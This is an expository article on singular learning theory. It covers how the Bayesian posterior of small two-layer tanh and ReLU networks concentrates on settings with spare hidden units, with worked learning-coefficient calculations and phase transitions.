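# How many hidden units the posterior of a small tanh or ReLU network uses, and when that number changes

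## Small networks, their posteriors and the learning coefficient

A two-layer neural network computes a function by adding up the outputs of a few simple nonlinear hidden units. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights, starting with a prior and updating it with data to give a posterior. In textbook statistical models, the posterior narrows steadily around a single point as data accumulate. A neural network's posterior may instead concentrate first around weights that use only one hidden unit, then shift to weights that use two when there is more data or a different target function. The mathematics behind such shifts is called singular learning theory and is largely the work of Sumio Watanabe. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the threshold for "nearly optimal" gets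 stricter.

### Teacher and student

With one input x and h hidden units the network is

f(x) = a₀ + a₁σ(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕσ(bₕx + cₕ).

Unit i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and a₀ is an optional constant. The activation function σ is either the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for negative arguments and leaves positive ones unchanged. We write w for all these numbers together and d for how many there are. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) uses the tanh form of this network. With several inputs, each bᵢ becomes a vector. Many papers count the inputs as a layer and call the same network three-layer, as Kurumadani does in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural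 Networks* (2026).

Most of the theory assumes a fixed teacher network with H* hidden units and a student network with H hidden units, where usually H ≥ H*. Inputs x come from a fixed distribution, and each observed output y is the teacher's value f*(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance s². The task is to infer the student's weights from n pairs (x, y). Kurumadani also allows H* = 0, where the teacher outputs zero and the observed outputs are pure noise. This case is the easiest to calculate and already shows most of the peculiarities.

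The prior φ(w) is a probability density over the student's weights, often a normal distribution centred on zero. The loss L(w) is the expected negative log-likelihood of a data point under weights w. With Gaussian noise it is the mean squared error in disguise:

L(w) = E[(f(x, w) − f*(x))²] / (2s²) + constant.

Let Lₙ(w) be the average negative log-likelihood over the n observed points. The posterior density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), where φ(w) is the prior. Let K(w) be the excess loss, which is the expected loss L(w) minus its minimum. Relative to the best weights, the density at w is multiplied by roughly exp(−nK(w)), so only weights with K(w) below about 1/n avoid a large reduction in density.

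### Two hidden units, one-unit function

Suppose a student has two tanh units with the same incoming weight, 1, and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(x) + a₂ tanh(x), with a₁ + a₂ = 2.

A tanh network with two hidden units can compute 2 tanh(x) in many ways, although one unit would be enough. If both units compute tanh(x), their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ can be any pair that sums to 2, such as 1 and 1 or −3 and 5. If the first unit computes tanh(x) and a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, the second unit's incoming weight and bias can take any values. In all these cases the effective hidden-unit count, the smallest number of hidden units a network needs to compute the function, is one. Farrugia-Roberts calls this number the rank of the weight setting and builds on Héctor Sussmann's 1992 theorem that a tanh network could compute the same function with fewer hidden units exactly when some unit has a zero incoming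 or outgoing weight, or when two units are identical up to sign.

Sussmann proved that if a tanh network has no spare unit, the only other weight settings that give the same function come from swapping units and from flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights. The sign flips change nothing because tanh is an odd function. A function that needs two tanh units therefore has exactly eight weight settings in a two-unit network, all isolated from one another, while 2 tanh(x), which needs only one unit, has whole lines and planes of them.

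If the teacher has one unit and the student two, every optimal setting of the student's weights has a spare unit, so the posterior concentrates around these settings as n grows. Settings with a spare unit have zero volume in weight space, but their neighbourhoods have positive volume, and the weights in those neighbourhoods compute functions that a single unit can nearly match.

### Why the posterior is not Gaussian

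*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a statistical model regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is strictly singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small changes in the weights. With Gaussian noise of variance s², its entry for weights wᵢ and wⱼ is the average over inputs of (∂f/∂wᵢ)(∂f/∂wⱼ), divided by s². In the example above, ∂f/∂a₁ and ∂f/∂a₂ are both tanh(x). Raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount therefore does not change f, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

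Doubling bᵢ and cᵢ while halving aᵢ never changes the output of a ReLU network, so its Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting, as Murfet and colleagues note. Tanh units can't be rescaled this way, and the matrix of a tanh network is degenerate only where the network has a spare unit.

In a regular model, the logarithm of the posterior is nearly quadratic around its peak when n is large, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n. This Laplace approximation leads to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for comparing models that includes a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. Under BIC, the penalty for a large neural network would almost always outweigh its better fit. Murfet and colleagues object that this argument rests on a mathematical error, because the quadratic approximation does not hold for networks.

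The posterior can be far from Gaussian even in a network with only two weights, a·tanh(bx). Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plot this network's posterior for two teachers at several sample sizes. When the teacher is zero, the optimal weights form a continuum with a singular point at the origin, so the posterior cannot be Gaussian. The optimal weights for the nonzero teacher are not singular, and in theory the posterior around them becomes Gaussian as the sample size grows, but at n = 5,000 it was still far from Gaussian. Degenerate weights can evidently distort the posterior at realistic sample sizes even when they are not optimal.

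### The learning coefficient

Since curvature is no guide in singular models, the theory measures volume. Let V(t) be the prior probability of the set of weights with K(w) < t. As t goes to zero, V(t) behaves like

V(t) ≈ C · t^λ · (log 1/t)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. The integer m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many weights remain nearly optimal even under a strict tolerance.

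In a regular model with d parameters, K is close to a sum of d squares near the optimum. The set K < t is then an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √t in each direction, so V(t) is proportional to t^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Sometimes K is a sum of only d′ squares and does not change along the remaining directions. Murfet and colleagues call this case minimally singular, and it has λ = d′/2. In general, networks do not reduce even to this form, and 2λ need not be a whole number.

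The one-unit network a·tanh(bx) with a zero teacher shows how a singularity changes the count. Wei and Lau work it out, following a textbook example of Watanabe's, for inputs spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, noise variance 1, and a uniform prior on the square where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The excess loss is

K(a, b) = ½ a² · E[tanh²(bx)].

For small b, tanh(bx) is close to bx, and K is close to a²b²/6. As b grows, the factor falls from 1/6 to about 0.12 at b = 1, but it never comes near zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. K is zero exactly when ab = 0, which means that either the outgoing weight a or the incoming weight b is zero. In the full plane of weights, these points form a cross made of the two axes.

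The volume takes one integral. The condition K < t amounts to ab < ε, with ε = √(6t). Where a is below ε, every b satisfies it, which gives an area of ε. Where a is above ε, b has to stay below ε/a, and integrating ε/a from ε to 1 gives ε·log(1/ε). Hence

V(t) ≈ ε · (1 + log(1/ε)), with ε = √(6t).

To leading order this is √t times log(1/t), up to a constant, so λ = ½ and m = 2. A regular model with two parameters has λ = 1. If the excess loss were instead (a² + b²)/6, a regular bowl with its minimum at the origin, the set K < t would be a quarter of a disc with radius ε and area πε²/4. For ε = 0.01, the region around the cross has an area of about 0.056 and the region for the bowl about 0.00008, a ratio of about 700, which grows as ε shrinks.

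The exponent ½ comes from the arms of the cross. Near a point such as a = 0, b = 0.5, K is approximately a constant multiple of a², so only the a direction matters. The crossing point, at the origin, contributes the logarithm. The local learning coefficient is the same volume exponent measured near a single weight setting. It is ½ at every point of this cross, with multiplicity 1 on the arms and 2 at the origin.

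Watanabe's general definition gives the same numbers algebraically. Heisuke Hironaka proved that any analytic K has new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of even powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ) and the prior's volume element is proportional to a product of powers uⱼ^(hⱼ). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together. In the one-unit example, a²b² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates, so both ratios are ½ and the multiplicity is 2. Kurumadani's formula for networks of any width gives the same values when the student has one unit and the teacher has none. With more hidden units, the change of coordinates soon becomes hard to find, and for many networks only upper bounds on λ are available.

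A ReLU unit with the same inputs and weights has K = a²b²/6 exactly, so it has the same λ and m. But ReLU has a corner at zero, so Hironaka's theorem does not cover ReLU networks in general.

The learning coefficient depends on the teacher as well as on the student. If the teacher is 0.5·tanh(0.5x) instead of zero, both directions matter at the optimum and the same student has λ = 1. Murfet and colleagues state the general rule that the coefficient is lower when the true distribution is simpler relative to the model. The prior affects the coefficient only if it goes to zero or infinity on the optimal set. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the example of Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice that is zero at the singular points. With this prior, λ is at least d/2, so the singular model loses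 its advantage.

### The free energy of a region

The posterior probability of a region W of weight space is proportional to the integral of φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)) over W. Minus the logarithm of that integral is the region's free energy F. Low free energy means high posterior probability, and a difference of 1 between two regions corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant,

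where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ and m are the region's own learning coefficient and multiplicity. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, state the formula in this form, with the empirical loss Lₙ at the region's best point in place of L. They note that comparisons between regions often use L instead.

The terms in log n follow from the volume calculation. Only weights with excess loss below about 1/n contribute much to the integral, and their prior probability is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this probability is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, ignoring constants. For the one-unit network with a zero teacher, this is ½ log n − log log n, compared with log n for a regular model with two parameters. At n = 1,000, these equal 1.5 and 6.9.

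Chen and colleagues use "phase", loosely by their own account, for a region whose lowest-loss point represents one kind of solution. In a small tanh or ReLU network, the natural phases are the regions around solutions with a given effective number of hidden units. A one-unit phase typically has a lower learning coefficient than a two-unit phase and, if the teacher has two units, a higher loss.

At small n, a simple but inaccurate phase can hold most of the posterior. Suppose its loss is higher than that of a more complex phase by 0.01 and its learning coefficient is lower by 1. With 100 data points, the complex phase's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 × 0.01 = 1, but its extra complexity raises it by log 100, or 4.6. With 10,000 points, the fit lowers it by 100 and the complexity raises it by 9.2. A hundred noisy observations barely distinguish the two functions, so the posterior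 depends mostly on how much of weight space yields each one. As n grows, the likelihood ratio in favour of the better function grows exponentially, while the simpler function's volume advantage grows only as a power of n, so the better function eventually dominates the posterior. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection because it compares regions of one model, whereas statisticians usually compare separate models.

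The formula is asymptotic, but comparing phases means using it at finite n. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone may not settle whether this is valid for a given network and range of n. The constant term also differs between phases, partly because the prior is denser in some regions than in others, and at small n this difference can outweigh the difference in λ log n. The formula also requires the lowest-loss point of each region to lie in the region's interior. A one-unit solution may violate this condition. If making two duplicated units slightly different lowers the loss, then the lowest-loss point of any small region around the solution is on the region's boundary, and the formula does not apply as it stands.

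### First-order and second-order transitions

Watanabe writes that in a classical model, confidence increases gradually with more data. In a singular model, the posterior can instead jump from one neighbourhood to another as the sample size increases, because a different region now has the lowest free energy. This is a phase transition in Watanabe's sense. Watanabe also reports a transition in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups, when a hyperparameter of the prior varies. The learning coefficient is different on the two sides of that transition. For small networks, the usual alternative to adding data is to change the teacher, for instance by turning the incoming weights of two teacher units towards each other until one unit can replace both.

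The terms first-order and second-order come from thermodynamics. In a first-order transition, the free energy curves of two separate regions cross, so a different region has the lower free energy on each side of the crossing. The lower of the two free energies is continuous at the crossing, but its slope jumps. Boiling water is the standard physical example. Near the crossing, both regions hold a substantial share of the posterior, and the weights between them may hold almost none.

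In a second-order transition, the existing solution changes shape, and no distant region takes over. An example is the single-weight loss L(w) = w⁴ − 2sw² plus a constant, where s depends on the teacher. The minimum is at w = 0 when s is negative, and splits into two, at √s and −√s, as s rises through zero. Leaving out the constant, the lowest loss is 0 before the split and −s² after it. Its first derivative with respect to s is continuous at s = 0, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to −2. The learning coefficient λ is ½ on either side of the split. At s = 0 the loss is w⁴, so the weights with excess loss below t fill an interval of width 2t^(1/4), and λ drops to ¼.

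With a finite amount of data, the posterior varies smoothly with the teacher setting s, and the kink appears only in the large-n approximation. At a first-order transition, a sampling experiment can find only a steep shift of posterior mass between phases over some range of n or of teacher settings. Sudden drops in the loss during gradient training are also often called phase transitions. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two because a transition in the posterior gives no information about training time, and either kind can occur without the other.

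## Parameter settings in which hidden units do no work

A weight setting is reducible if a smaller network of the same type could compute the same function, and irreducible otherwise. The settings at the centre of a one-unit phase are reducible. Tanh networks have only a few kinds of reducible setting. ReLU networks have most of the same kinds and some others.

### Spare tanh units

Farrugia-Roberts matches each condition in Sussmann's theorem with an operation that removes a unit:

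- If aᵢ = 0, unit i adds nothing to the output, and deleting it changes nothing.
- If bᵢ = 0, unit i outputs the constant tanh(cᵢ). Deleting the unit and adding aᵢ·tanh(cᵢ) to a₀ preserves the function.
- If two units have the same incoming weight and bias, one unit with outgoing weight aᵢ + aⱼ can replace them.
- If (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (−bⱼ, −cⱼ), one unit with unit j's incoming weight and bias and outgoing weight aⱼ − aᵢ can replace them, because tanh is odd.

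To find the effective hidden-unit count, delete the constant units, merge the units that match up to sign, and count the merged units whose outgoing weight is not zero. Take

f(x) = 3 tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(−2x − 1) + 5 tanh(0·x + 4).

The tanh network 3 tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(−2x − 1) + c tanh(b) has three hidden units, but only one counts as used. The last unit is a constant, and the first two merge into 2 tanh(2x + 1) because tanh is odd. If the second unit's outgoing weight were 3 instead of 1, the first two would cancel and the count would be zero, even though both have large weights.

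The second condition depends on biases and on the constant a₀. In a network without biases, a unit with zero incoming weight outputs tanh(0) = 0. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) describes the degenerate settings of that simpler network. Amari, Park and Ozeki note that biases add a further case, in which a change in one constant unit's contribution can be offset by changes in others, but they leave it aside.

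### How the pieces join

The teacher is α tanh(βx + γ) + δ, with α nonzero and β positive. The student has two hidden units and therefore seven weights. Its optimal settings fall into the following pieces. The equations are for the case where unit 1 has the teacher's signs and, in the first two rows, reproduces the teacher's tanh term.

| Spare unit | Equations | Free weights | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
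| Zero outgoing weight | (a₁, b₁, c₁) = (α, β, γ), a₂ = 0, a₀ = δ | b₂, c₂ | 4 planes |
| Zero incoming weight | (a₁, b₁, c₁) = (α, β, γ), b₂ = 0, a₀ = δ − a₂ tanh(c₂) | a₂, c₂ | 4 curved surfaces |
| Duplicate | (b₁, c₁) = (b₂, c₂) = (β, γ), a₁ + a₂ = α, a₀ = δ | a₁ | 4 lines |

The copies come from exchanging the two units and from flipping signs. All twelve pieces are connected, because each curved surface meets a plane where a₂ and b₂ are both zero, and each line of duplicates runs from a plane on which only unit 1 is used to a plane on which only unit 2 is used.

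Two units can swap roles along a path through the set without changing the function. The path starts with unit 1 at (α, β, γ) and a₂ = 0. Unit 2 has no effect on the output, so its incoming weight and bias can move to (β, γ). The units are now duplicates, so outgoing weight can shift from unit 1 to unit 2 until a₁ = 0. Unit 1 now has no effect on the output, so its incoming weight and bias can move to (−β, −γ). Shifting the outgoing weight back then leaves unit 1 at (−α, −β, −γ), its starting parameters with the signs flipped.

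Farrugia-Roberts proves more generally that a path of straight segments, passing only through other equivalent settings, connects any two weight settings equivalent to a given reducible one. Seven segments suffice if the function needs at most half of the available units, as it does here. A teacher that needs both of the student's units has only the eight isolated optimal settings from the previous section.

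The same pieces appear at a higher loss when one unit is not enough. If the teacher has two units, for example, the student can still compute the best one-unit approximation in all these ways. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem of Fukumizu and Amari about the duplicates: if the gradient of the loss is zero for the smaller network, it is also zero along the whole line of duplicates in the larger one. Whether that line is a valley floor or a ridge depends on whether the loss rises or falls when the duplicates move apart.

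Give the duplicates outgoing weights ga and (1 − g)a. Shift the incoming weight and bias of one by (1 − g)u and those of the other by −gu, where u = (u₁, u₂) is small. The first-order effects cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

g(1 − g) · a · E[r(x) · (u₁x + u₂)² · tanh″(bx + c)] / (2s²),

where r(x) is the student's error, f(x) − f*(x). If the expectation is positive for some u and negative for others, then some way of separating the duplicates lowers the loss, and the line consists of saddle points. If it has the same sign for every u, part of the line consists of local minima, either between g = 0 and g = 1 or outside that range. In a student with one input and no biases, u is a single number and the sign cannot vary, so some stretch of the line is a local minimum unless the expectation happens to be zero. Martinelli and colleagues found that adding biases removed almost all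 such minima from their networks.

If the line consists of saddle points, the lowest-loss point of the one-unit phase is on the phase's boundary, a case the free energy formula does not cover. This problem does not arise when the teacher has one unit, because r(x) is then zero everywhere on the set.

### Irreducible tanh networks

In *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) proved that the functions of irreducible tanh networks with n hidden units, restricted to a bounded set of inputs, form a smooth manifold. A smooth manifold looks like flat space near each point, without corners or crossings. For networks with one input and one output, this manifold has dimension 3n + 1, the full number of weights, so two-unit functions form a seven-dimensional manifold and one-unit functions a four-dimensional one.

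The hard part of the proof was ruling out close approximations far from any of a function's own weight settings, which might exist because two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights. Bioli and colleagues show that if a sequence of networks approaches an irreducible function with the same number of units, the networks' weights stay bounded. So when a two-unit student closely approximates a two-unit function, its weights are near one of that function's eight weight settings. Near those settings, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite and the regular theory applies for large n.

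With one input and one output, the manifold has n + 1 separate parts, which differ in how many units have incoming and outgoing weights of the same sign and so make an increasing contribution. A two-unit function can have two, one or no such units. An increasing unit can change continuously into a decreasing one only if its incoming or outgoing weight passes through zero, where the unit is spare.

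The bound on the weights fails when the limit is not an irreducible function with the same number of units. Bioli and colleagues illustrate a limit of near-duplicates with the pair

(1/h)·tanh((1 + h)x) − (1/h)·tanh(x).

As h shrinks, the incoming weights approach each other and the outgoing weights grow without bound, with opposite signs. The sum is a difference quotient that approaches x·tanh′(x). With h = 0.01, the outgoing weights are 100 and −100, and the sum is within 0.004 of the limit for inputs between −1 and 1. No tanh network with finitely many units computes x·tanh′(x) exactly. When more than two units merge, the limit can also include higher derivatives of tanh.

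Gradient training does approach this limit. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in the loss along which two units behave this way, and training from ordinary random starting weights often ended up in them. A posterior with a normal prior is much less likely to approach the limit. If the prior on each outgoing weight has variance 1, outgoing weights of 100 and −100 reduce the prior density by a factor of e^(−10,000) compared with zero. Outgoing weights of 2 or 3 reduce it far less.

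### Spare ReLU units

A ReLU unit's activation boundary is the input x = −c/b, where its argument changes sign. The unit is zero on one side of this boundary and linear on the other. Rescaling b and c against a, as in the previous section, gives every irreducible ReLU setting a continuous family of equivalent settings, but it does not make any unit unnecessary.

Units with a zero outgoing or incoming weight are spare for the same reasons as in a tanh network. Two ReLU units also merge if they share an activation boundary and are active on the same side of it. In that case (b₂, c₂) = k(b₁, c₁) for some positive k, and the first unit, with its outgoing weight changed to a₁ + ka₂, can replace the pair.

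Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes a 2021 master's thesis that demonstrated phase transitions in the posterior of simple ReLU networks by varying the teacher. Work of this kind needs a full list of the optimal weights, and its basic example has one input. The teacher is ReLU(x) and the student is

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x).

The two functions agree for all x exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1 and neither weight is negative. These settings form a segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At each end one unit has zero weight, and in between both units are active and share the slope. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, the excess loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² if both weights are positive, and to w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² if only w₁ is negative. By the second formula, settings near (0, 1) with slightly negative w₁ also have low loss. The low-loss strip along the segment has an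 area proportional to its width, but the extra area at each end is proportional to the width squared. The extra area therefore becomes negligible as the tolerance shrinks, and the local learning coefficient is ½ along the whole segment, including the ends.

Units that share a boundary but are active on opposite sides do not merge. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which no single ReLU unit can compute, even with an added constant. Such units do obey the identity

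ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that this identity, together with exchanges, rescaling, and zero, constant or mergeable units, accounts for every case in which two settings of a two-layer ReLU network compute the same function on all inputs.

Its main consequence is orientation reversal. By the identity, replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(−z) takes away the linear function z. If several units reverse at once and the linear functions add up to a constant, adjusting a₀ repairs the output. For example,

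ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1).

Both sides equal 2 between −1 and 1 and rise with slope 1 in either direction outside that interval. Inside it, neither unit on the left is active, while both units on the right are active and their slopes cancel. In general, a set of units can reverse together if the sum of aᵢbᵢ over the set is zero, and a₀ then increases by the sum of aᵢcᵢ.

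With two inputs, three units can do the same. Ramakrishnan uses incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, and sets all outgoing weights to 1. Reversing all three units and changing the constant from −6 to −10 preserves the function. This refutes an earlier lemma, because the example meets the lemma's conditions but has a symmetry other than exchanges and rescaling.

Orientation reversal doesn't change the number of units or the number of flat directions. If all the boundaries are distinct and lie inside the input range, the derivatives of f with respect to bᵢ and cᵢ jump or bend only at unit i's own boundary, so the derivatives for different units cannot cancel. The only flat directions are therefore the rescalings, one for each unit. The reversed setting is a separate place in weight space that gives the same function, and the posterior can divide its mass between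 the two settings.

### Dead units and bounded inputs

So far "the same function" has meant agreement on every real input, but data usually come from a bounded range. This doesn't matter for tanh networks, because tanh is analytic and so two tanh networks that agree on an interval agree everywhere. ReLU networks, however, can agree throughout the data's range and differ outside it.

If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, a ReLU unit is dead when c < −|b|, because bx + c is then negative throughout that range. Its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the network's output, and b and c can vary within a wedge that covers a quarter of the (b, c) plane. In the opposite quarter, where c > |b|, the unit is always active and computes a linear function. Two such units can compute nothing that one can't, because the sum of two linear functions is linear, and one always-active unit together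 with a₀ can produce it.

If b and c have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance, each wedge has probability ¼. A two-unit student then has at least one dead unit with probability 7/16 and two always-active units with probability 1/16. Half of the prior probability is therefore on settings that need at most one unit on these inputs, so degenerate settings can fill a large part of a ReLU network's weight space.

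The amount of freedom depends on the weights. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) measures it as the total number of weights minus the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. For a two-unit student with one input and seven weights, the difference is 2 if the two boundaries are distinct and inside the range and no weight is zero, because each unit can be rescaled. If one unit is dead, the difference is 4, with three from the dead unit's weights and one from rescaling the other unit.

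### Why settings of measure zero matter

Except for the conditions for dead and always-active ReLU units, every condition in this section is an exact equation between weights. If the prior has a density, a draw from the prior or the posterior satisfies such an equation with probability zero.

For ReLU networks, a 2020 theorem by Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert seems to support this conclusion. It covers networks of any depth whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two. According to Grillo and Montúfar (2026), the theorem shows that there is an open set of weight settings for which the only other settings that compute the same function, outside an exceptional set of measure zero, come from exchanging or rescaling units. Their paper, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extends the result to every architecture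 whose input and hidden layers have a width of at least two, without excluding the exceptional set.

An open set can be small, so neither theorem implies that almost every ReLU network has only these symmetries. That stronger claim is true for two-layer networks on unrestricted inputs, because every exception in Ramakrishnan's classification requires an exact equation to hold. It is not true in general for deeper networks, since Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of settings in which no unit is removable but the weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick found in experiments with randomly initialised ReLU networks that the probability of having no extra symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases and rises towards one as width and input dimension increase (*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*,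 2023).

Degenerate settings have measure zero, so a posterior sample is never exactly degenerate, but it can be so close to a degenerate setting that both fit the data almost equally well. Take a one-unit teacher and a two-unit tanh student whose first unit matches the teacher and whose second unit has a₂ = 0.01. This student strictly uses two units, as long as the second is neither constant nor a duplicate. However, the second unit changes the output by less than 0.01, so with noise variance 1 the excess loss is below 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. With n data points, n times this bound does not reach 1 until n is about 20,000.

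Such neighbourhoods are also large, because the weights of a spare unit need much less precision than those of a working one. Under a standard normal prior, a₂ lies within 0.01 of zero with probability 0.008, and the unit's other two weights can take any value. If all three weights had to lie within 0.01 of particular values, the probability would be at most 0.0000005.

Amari and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of functions. A prior that is smooth over weights becomes infinitely dense at the functions of smaller networks, because infinitely many weight settings produce each of them. They conclude that a smooth prior favours networks with fewer hidden units by an infinite factor. For small weights, the function of the one-unit network a·tanh(bx) depends almost entirely on the product ab. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the density of ab grows like log(1/|ab|)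 near zero. The density is infinite at zero, but the probability of any small interval around zero is finite and shrinks with the interval. The smaller network's advantage at a given sample size is therefore also finite.

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) measures how close a tanh network's weights are to a reducible setting. It defines their proximate rank as the lowest effective hidden-unit count that can be reached by changing each weight by at most ε. With a₂ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the proximate rank of the student above is at most one. Computing the proximate rank exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large network, but with two or three units one can check each way of removing a unit.

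Proximate rank can mislead in both directions. Farrugia-Roberts points out that a network can nearly compute a simpler function without being near any reducible setting. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the output of the unit tanh(x + 10) differs from 1 by less than one part in ten million, so the unit is effectively a constant. But its incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, far from zero.

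The opposite error arises from large outgoing weights. Farrugia-Roberts reasons that a network close to a reducible setting is approximately compressible, since similar weights give similar functions, but how similar the functions are depends on the size of the weights. In the near-duplicate pair with outgoing weights 100 and −100, the incoming weights are 1.01 and 1. Moving each incoming weight 0.005 toward the other makes the units identical, so they cancel. By proximate rank, the pair is therefore within 0.005 of a network with no working units, yet its function peaks at about 0.45. A prior that keeps weights and biases moderate makes both errors less likely. Under a standard normal prior, the density at a bias of 10 is e^(−50) times the density at zero.

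## Learning coefficients calculated for tanh and ReLU networks

Near a degenerate setting, the weights of a spare unit need little precision, and the learning coefficient λ measures how much less they need. In *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation* (2005), Aoyagi and Watanabe found exact values of λ for tanh networks with one input and one output. Aoyagi has since extended these results to more outputs and to some networks with several inputs. In March 2026, Kurumadani published an upper bound on λ for a wide class of smooth activation functions.

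These results are for networks without biases or a constant term, so f(x) is the sum of aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) over the student's H hidden units. The inputs have a continuous distribution on a bounded range around zero. With one input and one output, the student has 2H weights. If the teacher needs all H units, the regular theory applies and λ is half the number of weights, which is H. Each spare unit lowers λ further below H.

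### Two units and a zero teacher

Take a student with two units and a teacher that outputs zero. The Taylor series of tanh turns the student's output into a power series in x:

f(x) = g₁x − g₂x³/3 + 2g₃x⁵/15 − …

with g₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, g₂ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ and g₃ = a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵.

Different powers of x cannot cancel over a continuous range of inputs, so the output is zero for all x only if all these sums are zero. It is enough for the first two to be zero, because g₃ = (b₁² + b₂²)g₂ − b₁²b₂²g₁ and all later sums reduce to g₁ and g₂ in the same way. Near any optimal setting, K therefore lies between two constant multiples of g₁² + g₂². Constant factors don't affect λ, so λ can be calculated from g₁² + g₂² instead of K.

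To read off λ, this expression has to become a product of powers. The tool is the blow-up, a substitution that pulls out a small quantity shared by several variables. Start with the weights for which b₂ is no larger than b₁ in size, and write b₂ = b₁q. Then

g₁ = b₁(a₁ + a₂q) and g₂ = b₁³(a₁ + a₂q³),

and the volume element gains a factor |b₁|. Next, replace a₁ and a₂ with u = a₁ + a₂q and v = a₁ + a₂q³. This change of variables works unless q is 0, 1 or −1. The loss becomes

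K ≈ b₁²(u² + b₁⁴v²).

One more substitution, u = b₁²u′, adds a factor b₁² to the volume element and gives

K ≈ b₁⁶(u′² + v²), with volume element proportional to |b₁|³.

Wherever u′ and v are not both zero, K is now a power of b₁ times a nonzero factor. In Watanabe's formula, 2k = 6 and h = 3, so the ratio for b₁ is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3. A final blow-up at u′ = v = 0 gives a ratio of 1 for its new variable, and the earlier stages give 1 and 3/4. The smallest of these ratios is 2/3. The excluded values of q could give a smaller one, but the exact result is also λ = 2/3.

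If each unit had to output zero on its own, K would behave like (a₁b₁)² + (a₂b₂)², and λ would be ½ + ½ = 1. The true value is lower because the units' outputs can cancel. At tolerance t, most of the low-loss volume has incoming weights of size about t^(1/6). Weights of this size make the cubic sum g₂ small enough whatever the outgoing weights are, so only the terms in g₁ have to cancel. For t = 0.001, t^(1/6) is about 0.32, so these incoming weights are not especially small.

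Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, gives the general formula for one input and a zero teacher. With one output and tanh units it reduces to

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the largest integer with k² ≤ H.

For widths H = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. The multiplicity is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. When H is a perfect square, the formula simplifies to λ = √H/2, so a student network with 100 hidden units and 200 weights has λ = 5, whereas a regular model with 200 parameters has λ = 100.

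### The budget-and-shelves rule

Kurumadani's bound gives the same numbers without any blow-ups. It takes the form of a shopping problem. A shop has several shelves, and every item on a shelf has the same price. A customer with a fixed budget buys the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of an item, and wants no more than a fixed number of items in total. The bound is

2λ ≤ r + (number of items bought),

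where r is the rank of the Fisher information matrix at the setting in question.

Suppose the network has N inputs, M outputs and H − H* spare hidden units, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The calculation counts terms, one for each pairing of an output with a monomial in the inputs whose degree is a power in the activation function's Taylor series. For tanh, these degrees are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The degrees of the counted terms can add up to at most N(H − H*), the number of spare incoming weights, and the number of terms can be at most M(H − H*), the number of spare outgoing weights. The teacher's own units contribute r = (M + N)H*.

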